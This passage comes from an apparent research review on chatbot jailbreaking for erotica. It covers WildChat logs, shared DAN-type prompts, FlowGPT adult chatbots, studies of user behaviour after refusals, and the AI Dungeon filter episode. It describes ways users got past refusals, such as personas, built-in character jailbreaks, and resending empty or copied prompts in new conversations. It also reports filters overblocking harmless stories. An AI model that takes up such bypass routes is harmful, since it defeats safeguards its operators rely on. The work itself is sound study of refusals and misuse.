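Here too, 2% of fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The researchers estimate that there were about 10,000 fiction users, so roughly 200 people averaged more than 700 conversations each. The most prolific of them began nearly the same fan-fiction story thousands of times. When Gupta and colleagues counted just one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34% to 7.1%. If 27% of the fiction were still explicit, explicit fiction would fall from about 9% of conversations to about 2%. That last figure is rough, because the heaviest users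 may have had different tastes from everyone else.

A later release of WildChat contains 4.8 million conversations. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) found 275,635 story requests among its English prompts of at least 20 words. They classed 43.5% of these requests as explicit, compared with 8.5% of all the prompts they examined. Their broad definition covers fetish content and body humour as well as sex.

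The models refused about 23% of the explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others. A reply that tones a scene down may not count as a refusal, so some of the other 77% of explicit prompts probably produced less than the user asked for. Still, most explicit prompts didn't need a jailbreak to avoid a refusal. Deshmukh and colleagues also tracked how people edited their story prompts, and only about 7% of the edits were to prompts that contained a jailbreak. Even if all of those prompts were explicit, only a minority of explicit requests would have contained a jailbreak.

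Some of the repetition in the logs could come from people who were refused and kept trying. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped each story request with its edited versions and compared the groups. Among people who requested both explicit and non-explicit stories, the explicit groups were 1.78 times as large on average. When the comparison was limited to groups without any refusals, the ratio was still 1.54. Most of the extra repetition therefore seems to come from interest in the material.

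They also found that when a jailbreak appeared in one of these groups, it was in the opening prompt 83.1% of the time, and concluded that users usually plan jailbreaks in advance rather than resort to them after a refusal. That may be true, but their method could exaggerate it. They grouped prompts by comparing the wording of roughly the first 300 words or word fragments. If a user was refused and then pasted a long jailbreak in front of the same request, nearly all of that text would change. The new prompt would then start its own group, and the jailbreak would look planned. Even a planned jailbreak could be a response to refusals on another day or from another chatbot.

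All three studies draw on the same service, so they share any bias in who used it, and their agreement is not independent confirmation. The service probably attracted more than its share of people looking for erotica. It was anonymous, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this may have drawn people who wanted to say things they would avoid on a site that requires registration. Its address also circulated on several Reddit forums. Gupta and colleagues add that it lacked the usage limits of an ordinary account, which would have suited people who generate hundreds of stories. On the other hand, the notice that conversations might be published could have deterred people with private fantasies, and the data would miss anyone who had already moved to a permissive service.

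### Jailbreaks that people publish

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared in the year after ChatGPT's release, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. They grouped the prompts by similarity of wording and described the technique each group used, but did not count them by topic.

It does contain some hints of erotica. One of the 11 largest groups, active between August and December 2023, had "explicit" among its most characteristic words, together with terms common in roleplay prompts. The researchers found another hint by accident when they combined a jailbreak with a request for political campaign emails. ChatGPT declined to write them, saying its only purpose was to satisfy men's desires.

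Shen and colleagues also tested the jailbreaks on 13 forbidden topics. They worked 76% of the time on pornography, the third-highest rate. The success rate doesn't measure how many people wanted pornography, because the researchers chose the topics from OpenAI's rules and gave each one 30 questions. Most jailbreaking benchmarks likewise cover the harms their designers care about rather than a sample of what users try.

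Of the 803 accounts in the collection, 632 shared only one jailbreak prompt, while 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active account shared 36 in about eight months. Counting published prompts would therefore give a few people less weight than counting uses would, but it wouldn't show how popular each prompt was, and a single post could supply thousands of readers.

The best-known forum, Reddit's r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it and more than 229,000 by the time Reddit closed it in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). That is a seventeenfold increase, but ChatGPT also gained many users over the same period, and members may only read the forum. The membership figures don't measure how many people came for erotica, and the closure makes it harder to count them now.

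By then, much of the sharing had moved to websites, which from September 2023 supplied more than three-quarters of the new prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection. The largest source was FlowGPT, where people publish ready-made chatbots as well as prompts. In May 2024, Li, Han and colleagues examined 376 FlowGPT chatbots with an adult tag and at least 1,000 conversations each (*When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*, 2026).

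About 74% of them were characters for roleplay and another 17% were story generators. Only 15 or 21 (the paper gives both numbers) were general-purpose jailbreaks of the DAN type. Li and colleagues also analysed 307 conversations that users had made public. Depending on the classifier, 39% to 47% of these contained sexual content on the user's side, compared with 14% to 21% for violence. In 39 public conversations with DAN chatbots, the figure for sexual content was only 10% to 15%, and users asked for other things, including bomb-making instructions. This supports treating DAN as a mostly general-purpose jailbreak in the WildChat table, although the sample is small and users choose which conversations to publish.

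We can't use the FlowGPT data to estimate what share of jailbreaking is sexual, because Li and colleagues selected the chatbots for being adult. The share also depends on what counts as an attempt. Only 190 people created the 376 chatbots, which averaged about 70,000 conversations each, or some 26 million in total. Where a creator has built a jailbreak into a character, the people who chat with it may never write one themselves or even know it is there. The count could be a few hundred if it includes only the jailbreaks that creators wrote, or many millions if it includes every conversation that relies on one. Some of the chatbots may not need a jailbreak, since FlowGPT offers a choice of models, but we can't check because the creators' instructions aren't public.

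### Companion forums and company reports

Evidence from people who use AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, seems to suggest the opposite. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used three language models to classify 5,504 posts from Reddit forums about these products. Of these posts, 970 were mainly about the writer's own relationship with a chatbot. Only 73 of those 970 (7.5%) focused on sex or erotic roleplay, while companionship and romance each accounted for about 46%.

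This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are primarily about sex, but it is weak evidence about how often people use them for it. Each post received only one topic, so a post about loneliness that also mentioned erotic roleplay would count as companionship. A separate category for storytelling and roleplay may also have included some erotic posts. Fabes found the posts by searching for phrases such as "soulmate" and "I love", which would favour posts about affection over posts about sex. Some forums forbid explicit material, and people may be unwilling to describe their sexual fantasies even under a pseudonym.

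More importantly, posting about a chatbot is different from jailbreaking one. If a companion app allows erotic roleplay, its users can engage in it without attempting a jailbreak, while a user of a stricter app might attempt one every night and never post about it. Fabes's figure and the 66% from WildChat could therefore both be accurate. Forums devoted to jailbreaking have nearly the opposite problem, because people go there to discuss jailbreaks, and a clever new one makes a better post than another use of an old one.

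Company data would avoid most of these problems. OpenAI and Anthropic can see refusals, retries and accounts across their whole services, but according to Gupta and colleagues, their recent usage reports do not mention erotic content. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the companies may have included it in a broader category such as content creation. A report that sorts conversations by task would not necessarily separate erotic stories from other creative writing. Gupta and colleagues also point out that companies have little financial reason to be open about erotic use.

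Even if companies reported usage more candidly, the figures could mislead. If a strict filter drives people who want erotica to other services, the company will see few erotic conversations and may conclude that hardly anyone wants them. If it counts blocked messages, one person who resends a request fifty times will look like fifty people. The most informative figures would be the number of jailbreak attempts on each topic, the number of accounts behind them, and the number of ordinary requests on that topic the service had refused.

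### Why a large share doesn't show that strictness is to blame

Suppose that most jailbreaking really is for erotica. One might conclude that refusals of erotica are unusually provoking. But the share depends on how many requests of each kind a service refuses as well as on how users react. If R is the number of refusals and a is the number of jailbreak attempts per refusal, with s for sexual content and o for everything else, then:

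sexual share of attempts = (Rₛ × aₛ) / (Rₛ × aₛ + Rₒ × aₒ)

If the refusal rates that Deshmukh and colleagues report apply to their whole collection of story requests from WildChat, the models refused about 27,600 explicit requests and 3,000 others. Explicit requests would then account for about 90% of the refusals, and about 90% of the jailbreak attempts if users reacted to every refusal in the same way. Sexual content can therefore make up a large share of jailbreak attempts simply because many people want erotica and the models refuse it more often than other fiction.

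A rise in the sexual share of jailbreak attempts also wouldn't show that a stricter filter had backfired. Imagine a service with 1,000 jailbreak attempts a week, 660 of them for erotica. If the service halves the other 340, the sexual share rises from 66% to about 80%, even though attempts to get erotica haven't increased. The share could also fall while a stricter rule provoked more sexual attempts, if something else caused an even larger rise in attempts to write malware.

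The share is more useful for estimating how much a company could reduce jailbreaking by permitting erotica. If the WildChat table were typical and the prompts' names matched their users' aims, allowing all lawful erotica could reduce the number of attempts by at most about two-thirds and the number of people making them by at most about half. The real reduction would be smaller because some of those people would want content that remained forbidden. A company might care most about the number of attempts if it is worried about the workload on its filters, but it should care more about the number of people if its concern is how many learn to use jailbreaks.

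Whether strict filtering itself provokes jailbreaking depends on aₛ, the number of jailbreak attempts that follow each refusal of sexual content, and on whether aₛ rises when the rules tighten. Researchers would have to follow individual users from the moment a chatbot refuses them, because totals by topic can't measure this.

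## What do users do after a chatbot refuses them?

The people a chatbot refuses tend to ask for riskier things than other users, and they might have left early or argued whatever reply they got. Kireyev used public chat logs to separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the request. In about half of the cases with a precise estimate, a refusal made users less likely to send another message. But most of those who stayed kept pressing for what the model had refused, and about a fifth tried something resembling a jailbreak.

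### Comparing the same request with and without a refusal

The method relies on randomness in whether a model refuses or answers a given message. In the WildChat logs, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo open with exactly the same request, for a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and complied once. Because the requests were identical, they can't account for any difference in what users did next. With enough cases like this, a researcher can compare users who got a refusal with users who got an answer, almost as if they had been assigned at random.

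There are too few exact duplicates for a whole study, so Kireyev used four methods and checked how well they agreed. One pairs each refused request with a nearly identical request that the same model answered. The main method uses every conversation. It estimates how likely the model was to refuse, and how likely the user was to continue after a refusal or an answer, based on the opening message's meaning and its score on OpenAI's moderation tool. It then uses those estimates to compare refused requests with similar requests that were answered. The outcome is whether the user sent another message in the same conversation. Kireyev left out opening messages with moderation scores close to zero, because refusals are concentrated among messages with higher scores.

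The adjustment makes a big difference for some models. Users of Koala-13B, an early open-weight chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. The adjusted gap was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the original gap came from the kinds of request that Koala refused and the people who made them.

The study used 354,127 conversations with 15 models, taken from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a public website where people could try out different models. Because some models appear in more than one log, there were 19 combinations of model and log, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate.

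### How many users stop

In seven of the 13 combinations, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The table shows the continuation rates that these seven estimates imply.

| Model and log | Continue after an answer | Continue after a refusal | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), WildChat | 34% | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), WildChat | 28% | 14% | 49% |
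| Vicuna-33B, LMSYS | 30% | 18% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), WildChat | 31% | 21% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, WildChat, general sample | 18% | 10% | 42% |
| Vicuna-13B, LMSYS | 30% | 22% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, WildChat, sample of risky requests | 10% | 7% | 29% |

Most users stop after one exchange even when the model complies, so a drop of a few percentage points in the share who continue can mean that refusals drive away a large part of those who would have stayed. With the March 2023 version of GPT-4, about half of them left after a refusal.

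The other six combinations showed no clear effect, but some are stronger evidence than others that refusals make no difference. For GPT-4.1 mini, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.3, which rules out anything but a tiny change in percentage points. For one of the GPT-4o mini samples, it ran from a fall of 11.5 points to a rise of 1.8, so a substantial effect could easily have gone undetected.

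Near-identical requests can still differ in ways the method misses, such as a turn of phrase that marks a message as a jailbreak. Kireyev calculated that in six of the 13 combinations, such a difference would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the estimate. Mistakes in labelling refusals could also distort the results. When a different classifier labelled them, the estimated fall for Vicuna-13B shrank from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the other six falls persisted.

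A more basic limitation is that the method works only if a model is inconsistent, refusing some requests and granting similar ones. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 68% of the risky requests in its sample, and its refusals were so predictable that Kireyev had too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. A filter that always refused erotica would leave nothing to compare. The results therefore describe requests that a model sometimes grants, and users may react differently when a model always refuses.

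The three GPT-4 versions give only a weak hint about strictness. Among the requests with the highest moderation scores, the refusal rate rose from 11% for the March 2023 version to 42% for the November version, then fell to 26% for the January 2024 version. The effect of a refusal on continuation shrank each time, from 17.4 points to 13.4 to 9.8, rather than rising and falling with the refusal rate. The users may have changed over those ten months, so this doesn't show that people got used to refusals.

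### What the others send next

A user who stays after a refusal may have accepted it and moved on, or may be trying to get around it. To find out which, Kireyev had a language model sort 3,046 messages sent after a refusal and, for comparison, 2,000 sent after an answer. The percentages exclude empty messages.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
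| Uses jailbreak-style tactics or escalates | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Changes the subject | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4.3% | 1.9% |

Of the users who wrote something after a refusal, nearly four in five repeated the request or escalated, and about one in ten changed the subject. The figures for repeating a request can't be compared between refusals and answers, because after an answer the category includes ordinary follow-ups, such as asking for a longer version of a story.

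The jailbreak category covers personas, well-known jailbreak templates, manipulation and threats. In erotic roleplay, users may give the chatbot a character only because the roleplay needs one, so the category could include some people who weren't trying to get around restrictions. That error would affect the figures after answers as well as those after refusals.

Kireyev matched requests in the main analysis but not for the percentages in this table, so the table does not prove that a refusal triples jailbreaking. Someone who opens with a jailbreak is more likely to be refused, and probably also more likely to try another one, so part of the difference between 19.5% and 6.5% must reflect who gets refused. The figures also cover risky requests of every kind. Much of the content that moderation tools flag in WildChat is sexual, so much of this sample probably is too, but Kireyev does not report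 results for sexual requests separately.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only case where refusals seemed to keep people talking. Its users were 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue after a refusal, but the interval was wide, from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 22.2, because many of the conversations came from the same people. Of the messages that contained text, 78% repeated the refused request or escalated. The jailbreak share was 17.3% after a refusal and 4.6% after an answer.

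Of these users' follow-ups, 41% were empty. Sending an empty message makes the model produce another reply, and in a spot check Kireyev found that this reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. Users who discover this don't need an elaborate jailbreak. With the method that pairs near-identical requests, the estimated rise was 7.0 points, but it fell to 1.9 when Kireyev paired only requests from different users, because most of the apparent increase came from people who kept sending the same request.

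These users behaved much as the choice model from the earlier discussion of motives would predict, since trying again took almost no effort and often worked. Reactance may also have played a part, but the behavior in the logs can be explained without it.

### Fewer users but more attempts

A refusal seems to make users less likely to continue, but those who do continue seem more likely to attempt a jailbreak. The total number of attempts can rise even though fewer users continue. For example, if 40 of every 100 users continued after an answer and 6.5% of those used jailbreak-style tactics, there would be 2.6 attempts. If 30 continued after a refusal and 20% of those used such tactics, there would be 6, more than twice as many.

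The 6.0 is a little too high, because the 20% applies only to non-empty follow-ups, and 13% of the follow-ups after a refusal were empty. Correcting for this gives about 5.1. On these assumptions, the number of attempts would fall below 2.6 only if a refusal drove away more than 62% of the users who would otherwise have stayed. The largest fall in the table of continuation rates is 51%. If the same jailbreak shares applied to all seven model samples in that table, refusals would have increased attempts in every one.

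That conclusion depends on refusals having caused the higher jailbreak share. If the share would have been 6.5% with or without a refusal, attempts in the example would fall from 2.6 to about 1.7. For attempts to stay at 2.6, the share after a refusal would have to be about 10%, so refusals would have to cause a little over a quarter of the difference between 6.5% and 19.5%.

That seems likely, because a user who has just received the content has much less reason to attempt a jailbreak. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, where refusals caused about half of the users who would have stayed to leave, they would have to account for about two-thirds of the difference. It is much less clear that they did. Kireyev could settle this by applying the matched design to jailbreak-style follow-ups rather than to all follow-ups.

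Even a real increase in jailbreak attempts after a refusal would not show how users respond when a service becomes stricter. Users who expect a refusal may never make the request, or may take it elsewhere. They may also include a jailbreak in their first message, which a count of follow-ups would miss.

### Some users leave the conversation but not the request

Kireyev's outcome counts people as having left if they send nothing more in a conversation, but they may try again in a new one. Deshmukh and colleagues linked similar story prompts across conversations and found that, for 94.2% of the edited prompts, the closest earlier version was in a different conversation. People revising a story usually start a new conversation, and people who have been refused can do the same.

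In the same study, users were also more likely to resend a sensitive prompt unchanged after a refusal. After a refusal, 17% of prompts were unchanged copies sent within two hours, compared with 8% after other replies. Some people evidently resend a prompt because they enjoyed the story and want another. The comparison is within the same users, so the difference can't be explained by refusals falling mainly on persistent people, but users may care more about the particular prompts a model refuses.

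When users sent a refused prompt again, the copy avoided another refusal 36% of the time for the average user. Among people who tried both the old conversation and a new one, a copy got through 28% of the time in the new conversation but only 7% in the old one. This is probably because the old conversation still contains the refusal, and the model tends to stay consistent with the text before it.

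The fall in continuation that Kireyev measured overstates how many people gave up. In the November 2023 sample of GPT-4 Turbo conversations, 93% came from internet addresses that appear more than once. In one of Kireyev's examples, two conversations began with the same prompt, sent from the same address in the same month. The user abandoned the conversation in which the model refused and continued the one in which it complied. The abandoned conversation looks like a lost user, although the same person had the other conversation before or after it.

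For the same reason, counting follow-ups probably misses many attempts to get past a refusal. It is debatable whether an unchanged copy of a refused prompt counts as a jailbreak attempt, since the user hasn't written anything new to defeat the filter, but it certainly shows persistence. To measure the effect of its refusals, a company would need to follow accounts rather than conversations.

### What users report

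Surveys can cover people who would never use a public research chatbot. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week. They recruited these respondents in June and July 2024 from a larger sample designed to resemble the adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Nearly all the respondents used ChatGPT.

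The researchers report answers from 834 people, of whom 351 (42%) said that a chatbot had intentionally refused them, 186 once and 165 several times. About two-thirds of the 351 (231 people) said they had tried to make the chatbot produce what it had refused, and about half of those 231 had tried more than once.

This figure is much higher than we would expect from the logs. In the example with 30 users continuing after a refusal, only about 5 in 100 refused users attempted a jailbreak. One reason for the difference is that the survey asked whether people had *ever* tried, so someone who had met twenty refusals and tried to get past only one would count. But this can't fully explain the difference, because even if all 165 people with several refusals had tried to get past one, at least 66 of the 186 who recalled a single refusal (about 35%) must have done so too.

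The survey question was also broader than Kireyev's jailbreak category. Someone who rephrased a harmless question about contraception would count in the survey as trying to get the chatbot to produce something it had refused. Counting everyone who repeated the request, as well as those who used jailbreak tactics, raises the figure in the worked example from 5 in 100 to about 20. Adding people who started again in a new conversation would bring it closer still to the survey's figure. Memory probably explains some of the remaining gap, because people are more likely to remember a refusal they tried to get past than one they accepted.

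The survey can't show that refusals cause jailbreaking. Grosse and Ebert asked only people who had been refused about getting past a refusal, so the answers link the two by design. The 231 couldn't include anyone who started with a successful jailbreak and so was never refused. An interest in jailbreaking could also lead to refusals, since people who like testing a chatbot's limits will be refused more often.

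The motives were almost evenly divided. To explore the chatbot's capabilities or limits was the reason given by 129 people, while 121 wanted entertainment, 120 wanted information, and 103 gave more than one of these reasons. Curiosity is therefore common among ordinary users as well as the enthusiasts who invent jailbreaks. But the survey didn't offer sexual content as an option. Someone who wanted an erotic story might have chosen entertainment, and someone with a question about sex might have chosen information, so the survey didn't measure how often either happened.

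Two people wrote in their own reasons. One was writing a book, and the chatbot would not describe a gory scene in it. The other was sure the request was innocent and the chatbot had misunderstood it. Both reasons fit the idea that people feel entitled to get around a refusal they consider mistaken, but two comments are too few to tell how common that is.

Of the 520 men in the sample, 168 (32%) reported a jailbreak attempt, compared with 60 of the 380 women (16%). Similarly, restrictive labels in the older studies attracted male participants more than female ones. But the difference could also arise if men met more refusals, and gender did not predict jailbreaking in the researchers' regression analysis.

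### Does it matter how the chatbot refuses?

If abrupt or moralising refusals provoke people into jailbreaking, a company could reduce it by changing how its chatbot refuses, without allowing more content. Several experiments have tested how people feel about different kinds of refusal, but none of those described here measured whether participants tried to get around one.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate chatbot replies. Each participant saw eight requests and an assigned motive for making them, either innocent or malicious. The replies came in five styles: a direct refusal with no reason; a refusal with an explanation; an offer of related information instead; "partial compliance", which gave a vague, general answer without mentioning any refusal; and full compliance, which answered the request completely.

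Participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Partial compliance came second, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Whether the reply matched the participant's expectations mattered most, and the assigned motive made little difference.

This fits the suggestion that someone who receives a good romantic scene will be less inclined to try to get an explicit one. But a vague answer could also encourage people to push further, because it doesn't make clear that they have reached a limit. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because Zheng and colleagues wrote the replies in advance with a language model and participants couldn't respond to them. Participants did rate their frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again, but a frustrated person might leave, complain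 or attempt a jailbreak.

The requests were also mild. The category of dangerous or sensitive topics is defined to include pornography, but its five requests concerned lighting fires, meeting wild animals, network security, household chemicals and travel restrictions. People playing a part to ask about fires may not have felt much loss when the chatbot refused, but someone has more at stake when it refuses their own fantasy.

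An earlier pair of studies had similar results. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal, first for requests that a model was technically unable to fulfil and then for requests that its rules forbade. Participants found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful, and generally appreciated refusals that steered them towards something else. These are also ratings, so they don't show what participants would have done next.

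Explaining a refusal may help least when a filter is strictest. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* reports an experiment in which 599 people each rated 18 replies to factual questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals. With two refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. A strict chatbot may refuse an adult who wants erotica every time, which is a much higher rate than any the experiment tested.

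The chatbot in that experiment refused because it lacked information or had found conflicting information, not because a rule forbade it to answer. People may forgive ignorance more readily than disapproval, or they may find a clear rule easier to accept than a gap in the chatbot's knowledge. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot should refuse, and it may be just as poor a guide to whether people will try to get around the refusal.

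In practice, chatbots often refuse less tactfully than these experiments suggest they should. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 recent models and classified the replies. Refusals were usually explicit, and most models tended to say that the request was wrong rather than that a company rule forbade it. The researchers suggest that this may shame or provoke users, or lead them to rephrase the request. They didn't study how users reacted, so this remains a hypothesis.

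The closest thing to behavioural evidence is Kireyev's comparison of short and long refusals in the chat logs. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, continuation was 16.6 points lower after short refusals and 9.6 points lower after long ones. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 14.3 points higher after short refusals and practically unchanged after long ones. The intervals are wide, and refusal length was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the conversations could explain the results.

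If the pattern is real, a curt refusal makes some people leave and others try again. GPT-3.5 Turbo's users had found that sending an empty message often got them what they wanted, and they may have mistaken a one-line refusal for a glitch. A company that wants to reduce jailbreaking might achieve more by making sure the chatbot's next reply is also a refusal than by rewording such refusals.

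## Does jailbreaking rise when a service tightens its rules?

After several chatbot services tightened their rules on sexual content, complaints rose sharply and some users moved to rival services. It is much less clear whether users also made more jailbreak attempts, because no published account includes a count of them. The closest thing to a count comes from the WildChat logs, which cover a period in 2023 when OpenAI's models became much less likely to write explicit text. The logs show no surge in attempts, but attempts could have risen substantially without the increase being visible in the logs.

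### What a before-and-after comparison needs

To measure the effect of a stricter rule, a researcher has to know when it began. If a filter tightens over a whole year, other changes during that year could also explain a rise in jailbreak attempts.

The researcher also has to count attempts the same way before and after the change, which is difficult because the rule determines what counts as an attempt. If a service bans erotica it used to allow, a message that coaxes the chatbot into an explicit scene may now be a jailbreak attempt, though it was an ordinary request before. A new classifier may also catch messages the old one missed, so the company's own count can jump on the day it switches the classifier on, even if users are writing the same messages as before.

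The percentage of users who attempt jailbreaks may also rise because other users leave. Suppose 1,000 users of a service want erotica, and 100 of them attempt a jailbreak each week. The company tightens its rules, and 600 of the others leave. The same 100 people still attempt jailbreaks each week, but they now make up 25% of the users who want erotica, up from 10%. A researcher who looked only at the percentage would wrongly conclude that the new rules had driven more people to jailbreak.

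A comparison group, such as a similar service that didn't change its rules or the same weeks of another year, helps rule out other explanations for a rise in jailbreaking. Without one, ordinary growth can look like a reaction to the tighter rules, since a growing service will have more jailbreaks anyway.

Jailbreaking may rise alongside stricter rules because companies often tighten their rules in response to a scandal or a rise in jailbreaking. Suppose that attempts double each month from 100 to 200 to 400, and the company then tightens its filter. If attempts were going to double again anyway, the filter will seem to have backfired. If the rise came from one popular prompt that people were about to tire of, attempts will fall anyway and the filter will seem to have worked. A change that an outsider forces on a company for reasons unrelated to jailbreaking is therefore better evidence than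 one the company makes because of jailbreaking.

### OpenAI's model update of June 2023

WildChat ran continuously from April 2023 to May 2024, so its logs cover the weeks before and after OpenAI's model update of 27 June 2023. In April and May 2023, classifiers found toxic text, most of it sexual, in a larger share of the chatbot's messages than of the users'. After June, the chatbot's share fell sharply to below the users' share and kept falling. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the update. OpenAI already prohibited pornography, so the update changed how well its models enforced the existing rule.

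*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined what users did over the same period. It measured changes in toxicity with Cliff's delta, which compares every earlier message with every later one. Delta is the share of pairs in which the later message is more toxic minus the share in which it is less toxic. For the chatbot's replies in June 2023, delta was −0.217, which means that the later reply was less toxic in about 61% of pairs if there were no ties. The toxicity of the replies hardly changed in other months, apart from a small rise in the last one. For users' messages, the average change was only −0.04.

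This counts against a large rise in attempts. Someone who wants an explicit scene usually has to describe it, and to describe it again when trying to get past a refusal. If jailbreak attempts had increased several-fold after the update, users' messages should have become noticeably more toxic. Users don't seem to have written more elaborate prompts either. Creo and colleagues found that features such as length, vocabulary and predictability stayed almost constant.

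But toxicity is an insensitive measure of jailbreaking. One classifier flagged about 8% of users' messages in WildChat. Suppose a tenth of those, or 0.8% of all messages, were jailbreak attempts. If attempts had doubled and nothing else had changed, the toxic share would have risen only from 8% to about 8.7%. Even a tenfold increase would have raised it to only about 14%, a Cliff's delta of about 0.06 in ordinary traffic. Creo and colleagues treat anything below 0.15 as negligible. A rise would be easier to see in their own sample, which has a much higher proportion of toxic conversations, but only by a factor of about two.

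The changes in users' toxicity also varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.18, so in some months users' messages changed about as much as the chatbot's replies did in June. The average doesn't show what happened in the first weeks after the update, when any reaction should have been strongest.

Creo and colleagues also use an unusual definition of jailbreaking. They count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's message and the reply are toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's message is. They ignore intent because it is hard to measure in logs. By this definition, a plain request for a sex scene is a jailbreak, while a politely worded prompt that tricks the chatbot into helping with fraud is not. Plain requests could have fallen after the update while real jailbreak attempts rose, leaving the total about the same. The definition may also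 explain why the "jailbreaks" were no more complex than ordinary messages, since many were probably plain requests for explicit text.

The number of jailbreak attempts could also have changed while the level of toxicity stayed stable. If half of all users had left WildChat, including half of those who attempted jailbreaks, the number of attempts would have halved without changing the level of toxicity. People had chosen WildChat because it was free and anonymous, and they could easily leave for another chatbot when it became stricter.

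The update is harder to study because Zhao and colleagues suspended WildChat's GPT-4 service at almost the same time, to save money. The service had no traffic from July to October 2023, so its users had to switch to the GPT-3.5 service or go elsewhere. This may also explain part of the fall in toxic replies, since Kireyev found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused only 11% of the riskiest requests. Creo and colleagues place the fall in June, but an update on the 27th could have affected only the last four days of that month. Their June figure may compare June with July, or something else may have contributed.

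The same WildChat data allow a better test because they include the time of each message and a coded form of the sender's internet address. A researcher could count how often the best-known jailbreak prompts appeared in the weeks before and after 27 June, and how many addresses they came from. This would measure attempts directly, though it would miss jailbreaks that people wrote for themselves.

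### AI Dungeon, 2021

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues a story the player begins. Latitude, a startup, launched it in December 2019 and later ran it on OpenAI's GPT-3. Many players used it for erotica. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that a player who found a security flaw downloaded several hundred thousand stories from four days in April 2021. In a sample of 188,000 stories, 31% contained words that suggested explicit sex.

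That month, a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players' stories depicted sex with children, and OpenAI demanded immediate action. Such stories may not have become more common, as OpenAI may just have gained a way to detect them. Players had pointed out since the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

Latitude switched on a filter on 26 April without telling players. It was meant to block only sexual content involving minors, and Latitude promised to keep allowing erotica about consenting adults. The episode is relevant to lawful erotica mainly because the filter also blocked many harmless stories. It reacted to an "8-year-old laptop", and a player whose character was a mother could not hug her children goodbye before work. Latitude later apologized in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, explaining that it had very little time and that the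 alternative was OpenAI's own filter, which would have blocked all sex and fantasy violence. The company also banned players automatically, including some for text that the model had written.

Players protested immediately. According to Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content*, the game's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, had dropped to 2.6 about three weeks after the filter was introduced. Discussion on one Discord server was so intense that its moderators effectively closed it to get some sleep.

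Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes two main grievances: the false alarms and the discovery that Latitude's staff might read private stories. The anger was therefore not all about lost erotica. One player said the change felt less like having a toy taken away than like finding a hidden camera in the bedroom. A filter that blocked the same stories without human review might have provoked a much smaller protest.

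There is also some evidence that players left AI Dungeon. Many claimed on social media to have cancelled their subscriptions. NovelAI, a rival that planned to use an open-source model, had not yet released a test version, but its Discord server grew from zero to over 6,000 members within days. That is a large number compared with AI Dungeon's somewhat more than 20,000 daily players at the time, according to OpenAI's website. But joining a server is free, and some of the new members may have just been curious or may have kept playing AI Dungeon.

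None of the three news reports describes players trying to get past the filter. Some players posted screenshots of stories that the filter should have caught but missed, so a few may have been testing it. The reporters may have missed other attempts, or there may have been few. Latitude was banning people and reading flagged stories, which made attempts risky, and a more permissive rival was coming. Both the risk and the rival would reduce jailbreaking in the choice model from the earlier discussion of motives.

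In August 2021, Latitude ended its manual review of stories and reached a new agreement with OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) explains that a request that triggered OpenAI's filter would now go to one of Latitude's own models instead of being blocked. Under Latitude's later policy, AI Dungeon never moderates unpublished single-player stories or punishes anyone for them, although the model still has limits meant to stop it from generating content that sexualises children. The policy no longer deters players from testing those limits in private with the threat of a ban, and relies on the filter alone.

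### Replika, 2023

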